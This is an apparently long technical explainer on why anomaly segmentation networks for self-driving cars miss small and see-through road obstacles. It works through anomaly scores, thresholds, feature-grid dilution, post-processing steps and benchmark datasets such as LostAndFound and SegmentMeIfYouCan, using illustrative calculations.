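# Why anomaly segmentation misses small and see-through road obstacles

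## How an anomaly map is made and turned into obstacles

Anomaly segmentation searches a camera image of the road for kinds of objects that the vision software has no label for. It fails most completely when such an object is in the image, perhaps in plain view of a human driver, but the software's map of suspicious pixels contains nothing there that a threshold could pick out.

Anomaly segmentation grew out of semantic segmentation, in which a neural network gives every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list. In driving research the list mostly comes from Cityscapes, a large set of labelled street scenes introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) counts 30 labels in Cityscapes, but the anomaly benchmarks use only 19, including road, car, person and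 truck. For each pixel, the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and assigns the class with the largest logit. An out-of-distribution (OOD) object, such as a crate lying in the lane, is of a kind absent from those classes. The network still computes 19 logits for each pixel of the crate and assigns the class with the largest, so it labels the crate as road, car or some other class on the list.

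One might hope for at least a low probability on that wrong label. Often the probability is high. To turn the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of a pixel into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. A logit 2 higher than another gives about 7 times the probability, and one 8 higher gives about 3,000 times. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91 percent. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for road anomalies, describes the same overconfidence in segmentation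 networks given objects they weren't trained on.

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) tested something similar to a catch-all anomaly class on simulated street scenes, and it produced many false alarms. They used the probability of the "background" class, which holds everything outside the other classes, as the anomaly score. With the threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of the anomalous pixels, this score also flagged 69 percent of the ordinary ones, compared with 26.5 percent for a score based on the largest logit. They suggest that the background class may not correspond to rare visual features.

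### Four scores from the same outputs

An anomaly score is a number per pixel that is meant to be high where the pixel belongs to an OOD object. The scores of all pixels, laid out as an image, form the anomaly map. Four simple scores need nothing beyond the network's ordinary outputs. With the signs arranged so that high always means anomalous, they are:

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = -\max_k p_k \qquad\qquad s_{\text{MaxLogit}} = -\max_k z_k$$

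$$s_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k \qquad\qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

(The literature does not keep to one sign. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, print a table in which a high softmax probability means familiar and a high energy means unfamiliar.)

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel, and maximum logit to the 2019 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes. It peaks at $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) divides it by $\ln K$ so that it runs from 0 to 1. Energy pools all the logits into one number. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as an anomaly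 score, and the version above sets that paper's temperature parameter to 1.

A network with only three classes (road, car and person) might give one pixel of the crate logits of 4, 2 and 1. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table below. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The MSP score is −0.844 and the maximum-logit score is −4. The entropy is 0.844 × 0.170 + 0.114 × 2.170 + 0.042 × 3.170 = 0.524, or 0.48 when divided by $\ln 3$. The energy is $-\ln 64.7$, about −4.17.

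None of these values means much alone. What counts is how they compare with the scores of other pixels in the same image.

| Pixel | Logits (road, car, person) | MSP | Maximum logit | Entropy, 0 to 1 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | 4, 2, 1 | −0.844 | −4 | 0.48 | −4.17 |
| Ordinary road | 10, 2, 1 | −0.9995 | −10 | 0.004 | −10.00 |
| Crate with a confident label | 4, −4, −5 | −0.9995 | −4 | 0.004 | −4.00 |
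| Edge between road and car | 8, 8, 1 | −0.500 | −8 | 0.63 | −8.69 |

All four scores put the crate above ordinary road. For the confidently labelled crate, only maximum logit and energy do. Its logits are those of the road pixel with 6 subtracted from each. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP and entropy give this crate exactly the same values as ordinary road. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar inputs the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so adding them cancels much of the difference that a detector needs. In their real example, from an image classifier, a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

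MSP and entropy give the harmless edge between road and car a higher anomaly score than the first crate, which is an obstacle. On real maps, Hendrycks and colleagues found that both MSP and maximum logit raised false alarms along the borders between classes, though maximum logit did so less. They suggest that maximum logit does better because the largest logit stays about the same where one class changes to another.

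According to *TriScore* (2026), image classifiers give some classes systematically larger logits even when the evidence in the picture is no stronger, so a raw energy score reflects both how unfamiliar the input is and how large a class's logits usually are. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average logits, measured on familiar data, before computing the energy. Its argument concerns whole images, so it doesn't establish whether the same correction helps pixel by pixel on a road.

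### From scores to obstacles

A map of scores is of little use to a braking system, so the software has to turn it into objects. It usually marks every pixel whose score reaches a threshold, joins marked pixels that touch into regions, and treats each region as one suspected object. The default procedure in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* counts all eight surrounding pixels as touching and sets the threshold where pixel-level precision and recall balance best. On the road-obstacle images, it also discards any region smaller than 50 pixels, which would remove a correctly marked patch of 7 by 7 pixels.

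Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk counted missed objects and false regions at different thresholds. They used a network trained only on Cityscapes and 1,203 test images from LostAndFound, a collection of German street scenes with small objects on the road. At a threshold of 0.1 on the normalised entropy, the network missed 77 objects and produced 33,584 false regions, about 28 per image. At 0.7, it produced 10 false regions and missed 1,511 objects. The paper counts an object as found if a marked region overlaps it by even one pixel, so no pixel of the 77 objects missed at 0.1 reached a tenth of the maximum entropy.

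Choosing the threshold is also harder in a car than on a benchmark. In *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) argue that the best threshold depends on labelled OOD objects, which developers rarely have in large numbers. They add that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, and that a small shift greatly changes the result.

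OOD objects and road obstacles overlap but are not the same. A stalled car is an obstacle, but it belongs to a known class, so it should get a low anomaly score and be detected through the ordinary "car" label. A cow in a field beside the road is an OOD object but not an obstacle. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* therefore has one task for anomalies anywhere in the scene and another for anything on the road that a car should not drive over, known or unknown. One reason for the second task is that class boundaries are unclear. It is hard to decide, for example, whether a van or a rickshaw counts as a car. However, the benchmark's road-obstacle images don't test the difference between OOD objects and obstacles, because the organisers chose objects that are both, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes the same overlap.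 The LostAndFound labels make the distinction less clear in another way, since they treat children and bicycles as anomalies although Cityscapes contains both.

### Outlier exposure and mask-based models

Outlier exposure trains the network on foreign objects so that it learns to score such objects high. Developers usually cut the objects out of a general photo collection and paste them into street scenes, but some mix in whole photographs, as Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk did. They took 46,751 images without any Cityscapes objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and in each pass over the training data they mixed 297 of them with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The training still rewarded the correct label on street scenes, but on the foreign images it rewarded equal probabilities for all classes, which maximizes entropy. At the threshold of 0.7, misses on LostAndFound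 fell from 1,511 to 879, while false regions rose from 10 to 135. At 0.1, however, the retrained network missed more objects than the original, 99 compared with 77. Shoeb and colleagues worry that a network may overfit to the kinds of object used in this training, and they ask whether an object is still out-of-distribution if the network was trained on others like it.

Mask-based models change the step before the score. Instead of classifying pixels one by one, a model such as Mask2Former proposes $N$ regions. Each region $n$ comes with a membership value $M_n$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and with one set of class probabilities $P_n(k)$ for the region as a whole. The value of class $k$ at a pixel is then

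$$L_k = \sum_{n=1}^{N} P_n(k)\, M_n$$

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, looked at the learned slots ("object queries") that produce the regions. They switched off all the slots but one and found that, for most classes, a single slot could segment its own class about as well as the full model. Rare classes such as train, truck and bus were the exception. Each slot thus works roughly like a separate yes-or-no test for one class, and an OOD pixel should be one for which every test comes out negative. Their score, short for "rejected by all", adds up the class values after squeezing each with the hyperbolic tangent and reverses the sign:

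$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh(L_k)$$

With three classes, a road pixel with values 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores −0.77. A crate pixel that no region covers, with values 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, scores −0.10 and stands out. At an edge between road and car, the values might be 0.50, 0.45 and 0.02. Both large values count toward the score, which is −0.90, so the false alarm along the outline goes away. Nayal and colleagues also argue that deciding by region gives smoother maps that keep the shape of an object, which pixel-by-pixel classification tends to lose. The formula fails when the road region also covers the crate with membership near 1, because the crate then gets the same score as the asphalt around it.

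### Weak maps and diffuse maps

Suppose an object covers four pixels in the middle of a patch of road. The grid below shows anomaly scores from 0 to 1, with the object's scores in bold.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | **0.07** | **0.08** | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | **0.07** | **0.06** | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

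This map is weak because the object's scores hardly differ from those of ordinary road. A threshold of 0.3 marks no pixels, while a threshold of 0.07 marks three pixels of the object and five of the road, and only the bold type shows which are which.

In a diffuse map the scores respond near the object, but the response spreads over the surroundings, breaks up, or has no clear edge:

| | | | | | |
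|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | **0.24** | **0.33** | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.08 | 0.21 | **0.34** | **0.26** | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Here a threshold of 0.3 marks a zigzag of four pixels, two on the object and two beside it. A threshold of 0.2 marks a blob of ten pixels, covering the whole object and six pixels of road. A threshold of 0.4 marks nothing, so a badly chosen threshold can lose this object as completely as the weak map does. Unlike the weak map, however, this map still contains evidence of something near the middle that later processing can use.

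One such repair uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general model that outlines the object at a point or in a box given as a prompt. Shoeb and colleagues describe methods that take the prompts from an existing anomaly map. SAM then removes some of the false alarms and merges fragments into whole objects. They note that if the first network misses an object, SAM will miss it too, because there will be no prompt at that location.

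How clearly an object shows up in an anomaly map depends on the score as well as on the network and the image. The confidently labelled crate in the table of logits scores exactly the same as ordinary road under MSP and entropy, but it stands out clearly under maximum logit and energy. Smoothing or outlining the MSP map would not recover that difference, but computing maximum logit or energy from the same logits would. When an object's logits are close to those of bare road, none of the four scores can separate it from the road.

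## What calculation predicts: how size and transparency weaken the score

An object in plain view can have logits close to those of bare road because it covers very few pixels or lets the road show through. The calculations below roughly estimate how fast the signal shrinks in each case. They use camera and network dimensions from real systems, but the logits are invented and the rule for mixing them is far simpler than a neural network, so the results are predictions about a simplified detector.

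### How many pixels the object covers

For an upright object near the middle of the image, the height in pixels is

$$h = \frac{f\,H}{Z}$$

where $H$ is the real height, $Z$ the distance and $f$ the focal length of the camera, expressed in pixels. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, the paper that introduced the LostAndFound images, give a focal length of 2,300 pixels for pictures of 2048 by 1024 pixels. The Cityscapes camera seems to have been much the same, though the evidence is thin: in Lightrun's *mcordts cityscapesscripts about depth*, a copy of an online discussion, one user reports finding a value of 2,262 in the raw data. With either number, an object 15 cm high at 100 metres is about 3.4 pixels high.

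| Height of object | At 20 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 5.8 pixels | 2.3 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| 15 cm | 17.3 pixels | 6.9 pixels | 3.5 pixels |
| 30 cm | 34.5 pixels | 13.8 pixels | 6.9 pixels |

An obstacle's width and height in the image both shrink with distance, so the number of pixels it covers falls with the square of the distance. A box 15 cm wide and 15 cm high covers about 300 pixels at 20 metres and 12 at 100 metres.

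Flat objects take up much less image height, because the camera sees them almost edge-on. A board lying on the road takes up roughly $f\,C\,L/Z^2$ pixels of image height, where $C$ is the camera's height above the road and $L$ is the board's length along the line of sight. With the camera at 1.2 metres, a board half a metre long takes up about 0.14 of a pixel at 100 metres.

Shrinking the image before analysis leaves an object with even fewer pixels. Zhao and colleagues note that evaluations on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, resize the pictures from 1280 by 720 to 1024 by 512 pixels. That would reduce an object's height from 3.4 pixels to 2.4.

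Some methods can still detect obstacles that are only a few pixels high. Pinggera and colleagues compared images from two cameras mounted side by side and tested whether the geometry of each small patch fitted a road surface or an upright obstacle. They report finding obstacles 5 cm high at 20 metres with few false alarms, and by the formula such an obstacle is just under 6 pixels high. Their method used geometry and no class labels, so their result doesn't show that a segmentation network would do as well with the same pixels.

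### How the feature grid dilutes it

A segmentation network internally describes the image on a grid of cells coarser than the pixels. The stride is the number of image pixels between neighbouring cells. With a stride of 8, a common setting, each cell covers a block of 8 by 8, or 64, pixels. An object of 3 by 3 pixels fills 9 of them, or 14 percent of the block.

That is the favourable case, in which the whole object falls inside one block. If objects land at random, this happens a little over half the time (6 of the 8 possible positions in each direction, so 36 of 64). Otherwise the object straddles two or four blocks. When it straddles four, it covers at most 4 of the 64 pixels in any one block, about 6 percent.

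A larger stride reduces the share of a cell that the same 9 pixels fill, from 56 percent at stride 4 to 3.5 percent at stride 16 and 0.9 percent at stride 32.

Each grid cell holds many numbers, often hundreds, and could in principle record that one corner of its block contains something odd. But ordinary training rewards the network only for labeling street scenes correctly, and for that purpose a cell that is 86 percent asphalt is best described as road. How much information about the object survives therefore depends on what the network has learned, not on the stride alone.

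### What transparency takes away

For a see-through object, the light reaching a pixel is a blend:

$$I = \alpha\,O + (1-\alpha)\,B$$

Here $O$ is the light from the object itself, $B$ is the light from the background, and $\alpha$ is the opacity. Suppose the asphalt has a brightness of 100 and the object would have a brightness of 180 if it were opaque. At an opacity of 0.3, the pixel has a brightness of 0.3 × 180 + 0.7 × 100 = 124. The object's contrast with the road drops from 80 to 24.

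The equation applies to nets and wire mesh as well as to glass and plastic film. When a net or mesh is so far away that its gaps are smaller than a pixel, it behaves like a sheet whose opacity is the fraction of its area covered by strands. The equation also applies to pixels along the edge of any opaque object, since these blend the object with its background, and nearly all the pixels of a very small object are edge pixels.

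Glass often doesn't follow the equation because it reflects the sky and bends the light from behind. These effects can make it much more visible than its opacity suggests, or make it look like something else. The equation also applies to light intensity, but image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so blending the stored values is only approximately right.

Size and transparency combine by multiplication. If $n$ pixels of an object with opacity $\alpha$ fall in a cell, and the stride is $S$, the object's share of that cell is

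$$s = \alpha\,\frac{n}{S^2}$$

For 9 pixels at stride 8 and an opacity of 0.3, the share is 0.3 × 9/64, or about 4 percent.

### What happens to the score

To get from a share to a score one needs some rule for how the network responds to a mixture. The simplest is that the logit mixes in the same proportion:

$$z_{\text{cell}} = (1-s)\,z_{\text{road}} + s\,z_{\text{object}}$$

Suppose the logit for "road" averages 10 on bare road and would be 2 in a cell filled by the object. Cracks, shadows and patches of tar make the logit vary between road cells, and we assume this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. We also assume that "road" remains the largest logit, so that it determines the maximum-logit score.

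| Object in the cell | Share | Logit for "road" | Distance below the road average | Bare-road cells scoring at least as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels, opaque | 14% | 8.9 | 1.1 standard deviations | 13% |
| 9 pixels, opacity 0.3 | 4% | 9.7 | 0.3 standard deviations | 37% |
| Whole cell, opacity 0.3 | 30% | 7.6 | 2.4 standard deviations | 0.8% |
| Whole cell, opaque | 100% | 2.0 | 8 standard deviations | practically none |

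An image of 2048 by 1024 pixels has 32,768 cells at stride 8. If a third of them show road, a threshold low enough to catch the small opaque object would also flag about 1,400 cells of bare road, or about 4,000 to catch the small see-through object. Both maps are weak because the object's score lies well within the ordinary scatter of bare-road scores.

The softmax score does no better. If the next-largest logit is 2 throughout, the probability of "road" is 0.9997 on bare road and 0.9990 in the cell with the small opaque object, a difference of less than a thousandth.

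An opaque object must fill 24 of a cell's 64 pixels (37.5 percent) to lower the cell's score to three standard deviations below the road average. Such an object is about 5 pixels across, which by the projection formula is the size of a 15 cm box at about 70 metres. An object with an opacity of 0.3 cannot lower any single cell's score that far, however large it is, because its share of the cell cannot exceed 30 percent.

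A large see-through sheet has an advantage over a tiny object because it covers many cells. If the variation in neighbouring cells were independent, averaging 16 of them would cut the scatter to a quarter and leave the sheet almost ten standard deviations below the road. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring cells draw on overlapping parts of the image. A pixel-by-pixel threshold does no such averaging, but later processing could. A see-through object of 9 pixels is too small for averaging to help.

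### Where the simple model stops

Real networks are not linear. Between layers they apply operations such as setting negative values to zero, so the response to a mixture of road and object can be far from the weighted average of the responses to each. A small object with a hard, bright edge may activate edge-sensitive parts of the network and lower the road logit by much more than its 14 percent share. Context can also work in either direction, because each cell draws on an area much larger than its own 64 pixels. Smooth asphalt around an object may pull the cell back towards "road", while an object that interrupts a lane marking may disturb the logits over a wide area.

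For these reasons the model cannot predict the distance at which a particular detector loses a particular object, rank detectors, or guarantee that the score weakens steadily as an object shrinks. The geometric part, which gives the number of pixels available to the network and the contrast in them, holds for any network. To test the rest directly, an experiment could paste one object into one road scene at many sizes and opacities and record the logits each time.

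### How upsampling spreads a response

Suppose the network does respond strongly in one cell. To produce an anomaly map as large as the image, the software has to fill in values between the cells. It usually does this by bilinear interpolation, which changes linearly from one cell's value to the next. At stride 8, a single high cell becomes a tent-shaped bump 16 pixels wide at the base.

If the score is 0.9 in that cell and 0.1 in all the others, a threshold of 0.5 marks about 39 pixels. Even if all 9 pixels of the object lie inside that patch, the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap divided by the area the two cover together, is only 0.23. A threshold of 0.3 marks about 103 pixels and gives an IoU of at most 0.09. A threshold of 0.7 shrinks the patch to roughly the size of the object, but the patch sits at the centre of the cell and the object may be near a corner, so the two may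 barely overlap.

The 50-pixel minimum in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* would throw away the 39-pixel patch and keep the 103-pixel one, though the smaller patch fits the object better.

Upsampling a weak, diffuse map can't strengthen it, because interpolated values lie between those of the surrounding cells. The small opaque object's 1.1 standard deviations can therefore spread out but can't grow. Many networks reduce this problem by feeding finer detail from an early layer into the last stage, which can sharpen the outline, provided the early layer responded to the object.

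### Standardized Max Logits, step by step

Some methods clean up the map after upsampling. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021), by Sanghun Jung and four co-authors, does this in three steps without retraining the network. The steps aim to remove false alarms, but the second and third replace a pixel's score with values from its surroundings, which could weaken the score of a small object.

**Standardising.** Because the typical size of the largest logit differs from class to class, the method measures, for each class $c$, the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the largest logit over all training pixels that the network assigns to that class. A new pixel with largest logit $L$ and predicted class $c$ then gets the value

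$$S = \frac{L-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

and the anomaly score is $-S$. If "road" has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and "pole" has mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, a largest logit of 7 gives −3 for a pixel labelled road and +0.67 for one labelled pole. The first is suspicious and the second isn't.

This step cannot make the small object from the earlier table easier to detect. If the network labels it road, its logit of 8.9 becomes −1.1, but the surrounding road pixels go through the same conversion, so the object stands out from them as little as before.

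Boundary suppression is meant to remove the false alarms that occur where one predicted class meets another. It marks a band along every such edge and overwrites it with values from outside the band. According to *Supplementary for Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, 2021), the band starts 8 pixels wide and loses one pixel on each side per pass, over four passes, so its depth on each side is 4 pixels in the first pass, then 3, 2 and 1.

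In each pass, a pixel in the band takes the average of the pixels in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood that lie outside the band. In the first pass, only the outermost pixels of the band have such neighbours. In the second pass the band is narrower, so the pixels just overwritten now lie outside it and supply values to the next pixels inward. After four passes, the values have reached the edge.

Deep inside the band, a pixel has no neighbours outside it, and the published formula then divides by zero. The natural reading is that such a pixel keeps its old value until a later pass reaches it. On that assumption, and measuring the distance to an edge in horizontal plus vertical steps, one can work out what happens to small objects on the road:

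- If the network labels the object "road", there is no predicted edge around it and this step leaves it alone. The exception is an object lying against another edge, such as the kerb. One that fits entirely within the 4 pixels next to the kerb disappears, because ordinary road values flow over it.
- A patch of 2 by 2 pixels with a label of its own disappears in the last pass. Each of its pixels has just one neighbour outside the band, diagonally across the corner, and that neighbour is road.
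- In a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with its own label, the middle pixel keeps its score and passes it to the four pixels beside it. The corners become half object and half road.
- A long strip one or two pixels thick mostly survives, because the road pixels on both sides of it are also in the band and can't overwrite it. It loses only its ends.

An object as thin as a class boundary doesn't necessarily vanish along with the boundary. Whether it does depends largely on its shape, its label and what lies next to it, and also on how a program handles the division by zero.

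**Dilated smoothing.** The last step replaces each value with a weighted average over a 7 by 7 grid of points spaced 6 pixels apart, so the grid reaches 18 pixels in every direction. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grid step. This step is meant to smooth out small isolated errors on surfaces such as the road.

The centre point of the grid has a weight of 0.16. If an object is at most 6 pixels wide and high, no more than one of the 49 points can fall on it at a time, so at most 16 percent of the smoothed value comes from the object and the rest comes from its surroundings.

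| Size of object in pixels | Most of its contrast that smoothing can leave |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 wide and high | 16% |
| 7 to 12 wide and high | 41% |
| 13 to 18 wide and high | 78% |
| At least 37 wide, up to 6 high | 40% |

These figures assume a response with sharp edges. Upsampling a single cell instead makes a tent-shaped bump, whose peak keeps 27 percent of its height because some of the neighbouring points fall on the bump's slopes.

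Smoothing also reduces the scatter of the road scores, which partly makes up for the loss. If the errors at the 49 points were independent, the scatter would fall to 28 percent of its original value. An object of up to 6 pixels that stood 6 standard deviations away from the road would then stand 3.4 away, and one that stood 2 away would stand 1.1 away. So smoothing shouldn't erase a small object with a strong response, but it removes much of a faint object's already small separation from the road.

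In his awesome-davian summary, *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung acknowledges that smoothing can remove small obstacles along with the false alarms, and he leaves the problem to future work.

The published tests show that the method helps overall, but they provide little evidence about the smallest objects. The supplement reports average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, a selection of LostAndFound images. This pixel-level metric is high when anomalous pixels rank above ordinary ones, and its maximum is 100. For one version of the network, average precision was 7.89 with maximum softmax probability, 22.58 with maximum logit and 31.38 with the full method. In a separate test with the standard version, it rose from 33.25 to 36.55 when the spacing of the smoothing points increased from 1 pixel to 6, then fell to 35.64 at a spacing of 10.

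By the same arithmetic, an object of 3 by 3 pixels would keep 78 percent of its contrast at a spacing of 1, but only 16 percent at a spacing of 6. Benchmark results are still better at 6 because the measure adds up pixels from whole images, so the object's 9 pixels hardly affect it, while speckle across a wide road affects it heavily.

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Mask2Anomaly*, object that boundary suppression and smoothing need tuning for each dataset. A table in their paper is consistent with this objection. On the Fishyscapes images, Standardized Max Logits scores 31.67 and maximum softmax probability scores 1.77 on a similar pixel-level metric. On the road-obstacle images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, the order reverses: Standardized Max Logits scores 3.4 and maximum softmax probability scores 15.72. The table doesn't isolate the reason, so it doesn't prove that smoothing removed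 the obstacles.

### Why a mask-based model may find no region

A mask-based model can miss a tiny object at several stages. Ordinary training matches each of the model's slots either to a labelled region or to "no object". No labelled region has the outline of an unknown crate, so training doesn't reward a slot for drawing one. The number of slots is unlikely to be the limit, since Mask2Anomaly has 100.

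Resolution is more likely to be the problem. The slots in Mask2Anomaly gather information from feature grids at 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image resolution, where the 9 pixels of a 3 by 3 object fill 14, 3.5 and 0.9 percent of a cell, respectively. Mask2Former, the model it builds on, also uses masked attention: at each stage, a slot uses only the cells where its previous mask was at least 0.5. Suppose a slot's previous mask fit the object perfectly. If the software averages this mask down to the 1/8 grid, the cell containing the object gets a value of 0.14, so the slot can no longer use it. To reach 0.5, the object would have to fill 32 of the cell's 64 pixels, which would make it between 5 and 6 pixels across. At 1/32, it would have to be about 23 pixels across.

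Rai and colleagues criticise masked attention for a related reason. They show an example in which it gives background anomalies very low attention, and say the model can then miss them entirely. They add a second attention term for everything outside the slot's mask, and present it as a fix for missed background anomalies, which need not be small.

An object without its own region can still be detected. Mask2Anomaly scores each pixel as 1 minus its largest class value, so, as with RbA, the object is missed only if the road region covers it.

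Here the mixing model predicts a more than proportional loss. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, converts a raw number into a pixel's membership in the road region, a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the raw number is 6 on road and would be −6 in a cell filled by the object, and that the region has a 0.98 probability of being road.

| Share of the cell that is object | Raw number | Membership in road | Anomaly score |
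|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.02 |
| 14% | 4.3 | 0.987 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.51 |
| 100% | −6.0 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

When the object fills 14 percent of the cell, the score moves only about 1 percent of the way from its value on road to its value on the object. The score changes very quickly when the object fills about half the cell. This sharp change would explain why mask-based models produce such clean maps. It also suggests that they may lose a small object abruptly, with hardly any diffuse response for later processing to recover.

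Mask2Anomaly's final clean-up may also erase the score of a small unknown object. It multiplies the anomaly map by a second mask to remove false alarms on surfaces such as buildings and sky. In the paper's description, this mask is 0 on those surfaces and 1 everywhere else. In its formula, however, the mask is 1 only where the model has found a road region or a countable object with more than 95 percent confidence. A small unknown object would have its high score on pixels that no region covers. The mask as described would keep that score, but the formula sets it to zero.

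However, Mask2Anomaly scores 93.3 on the road-obstacle images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, the highest in its paper's comparison. Mask-based models clearly find many obstacles on roads, whether or not they detect objects of 9 pixels. But the score counts pixels, so it would stay high even if the smallest obstacles were missing from the maps.

### Why a reconstruction may differ too little

*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) describes a different approach, based on reconstruction. A segmentation network labels the scene, a second network generates a realistic street image from the labels alone, and a third compares that image with the photograph. If the first network labels a box as road, the generated image shows plain asphalt where the photograph shows a box.

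In principle, comparing the photograph with an image generated from the label map suits the objects that the simple scores miss. Di Biase and colleagues give the example of boxes that the segmentation network labels as road. The network is confident, so its entropy is too low to reveal them, but the generated image still differs from the photograph.

The size of that difference follows from the opacity equation. Let $B$ be the real road behind the object and $B'$ the painted road. Then

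$$I - B' = \alpha\,(O-B) + (B-B')$$

The first term is the object and the second is the error in the painting. With the brightness values used earlier, an opaque object differs from the road by 80, and one with an opacity of 0.3 differs by 24. If the painted asphalt is often off by 20 or 30, the see-through object can't be distinguished from the errors. Those figures are invented, but they are not unreasonable for a picture made without knowledge of the real road's colour.

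Di Biase and colleagues avoid comparing brightness directly because the label map carries no information about colour or appearance. Instead, they compare features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, which respond more to content and structure. This should make the method less sensitive to harmless changes in the shade of the asphalt, but it may also make the method less sensitive to a faint film or pane that changes little except the shade.

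Reduced resolution further weakens the score for small objects. The segmentation network works on the full 2048 by 1024 pixels, but the painting has half that resolution in each direction, and the comparison is made at a quarter. At a quarter of the resolution, an object 3.4 pixels high is less than one pixel high. If the 3 by 3 object falls within a single block of 4 by 4 pixels, it makes up 56 percent of the reduced pixel, or 17 percent at an opacity of 0.3. If it straddles four blocks, its largest share is 25 percent, or 7.5 percent at the same opacity. The comparison network then condenses the picture further. Di Biase and colleagues chose the lower resolution to save memory and time, so a faster computer could avoid that part of the loss. The painted road would still differ from the real one.

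## Benchmark results: how small objects are counted and how often they are found

A pixel-level score such as Mask2Anomaly's 93.3 on road obstacles is hard to interpret for the smallest obstacles. The score depends on the size of the obstacles in the test images, which parts of the images the benchmark counted, and how it combined the results.

### Where the test objects come from

The oldest set in regular use is LostAndFound, from 2016. Its creators placed objects on streets in Germany and filmed them with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Only the road and the objects on it are labelled, so a false alarm on a house front does not count against a detector. The 1,203 test images contain 1,864 labelled obstacles, but many images are neighbouring frames of one video. Chan and colleagues show a sequence that contributes 18 almost identical images. They also made a cleaned version, LostAndFound-NoKnown,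 which leaves out the children, the bicycles and the faulty labels. Its 1,043 images contain 1,709 obstacles, but of only seven kinds and in twelve scenes, so the number of independent trials is far smaller than either total.

Fishyscapes (2019) reuses some LostAndFound images, with corrected labels that extend beyond the road. Another part, Fishyscapes Static, contains street scenes with foreign objects pasted in. Outlier exposure also trains models on pasted objects. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes out of their comparison partly because a model may get used to the artificial look of such objects and do worse on real ones.

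*SegmentMeIfYouCan* has two datasets of its own. For the Anomaly track (RoadAnomaly21), the organisers collected 100 web photographs in which an animal, an unusual vehicle or some other unknown object may appear anywhere in the image. For the Obstacle track (RoadObstacle21), they placed objects on roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed them from various distances. The obstacles range in size from 18 to 77,435 pixels, a factor of about 4,300.

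The number of test images in RoadObstacle21 differs between papers. Chan and colleagues count 327 and mention another 85, taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, which they left out of their experiments because these scenes look so different from the training images. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) count 412 in *OoDIS*, the sum of 327 and 85, apparently because they include the images that Chan and colleagues left out. The earlier paper's breakdown by scene supports this explanation, since its seven scenes other than night and snowstorm add up to 327. Two scores on "RoadObstacle21" may therefore refer to test sets of quite different difficulty.

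OoDIS relabels existing photographs from the two *SegmentMeIfYouCan* sets and the LostAndFound part of Fishyscapes, 787 test images in all. It labels every object separately, so a flock of sheep counts as dozens of objects instead of one large patch. The count for RoadObstacle21 rises from 388 connected patches to 557 objects, though some of the increase probably comes from the 85 extra images.

| Set | Test images | Labelled patches | Share of image evaluated | Average patch, share of image |
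|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | 1,203 | 1,864 | 15% | 0.08% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation part | 100 | 165 | 81% | 0.13% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 262 | 96% | 4.12% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 388 | 39% | 0.10% |

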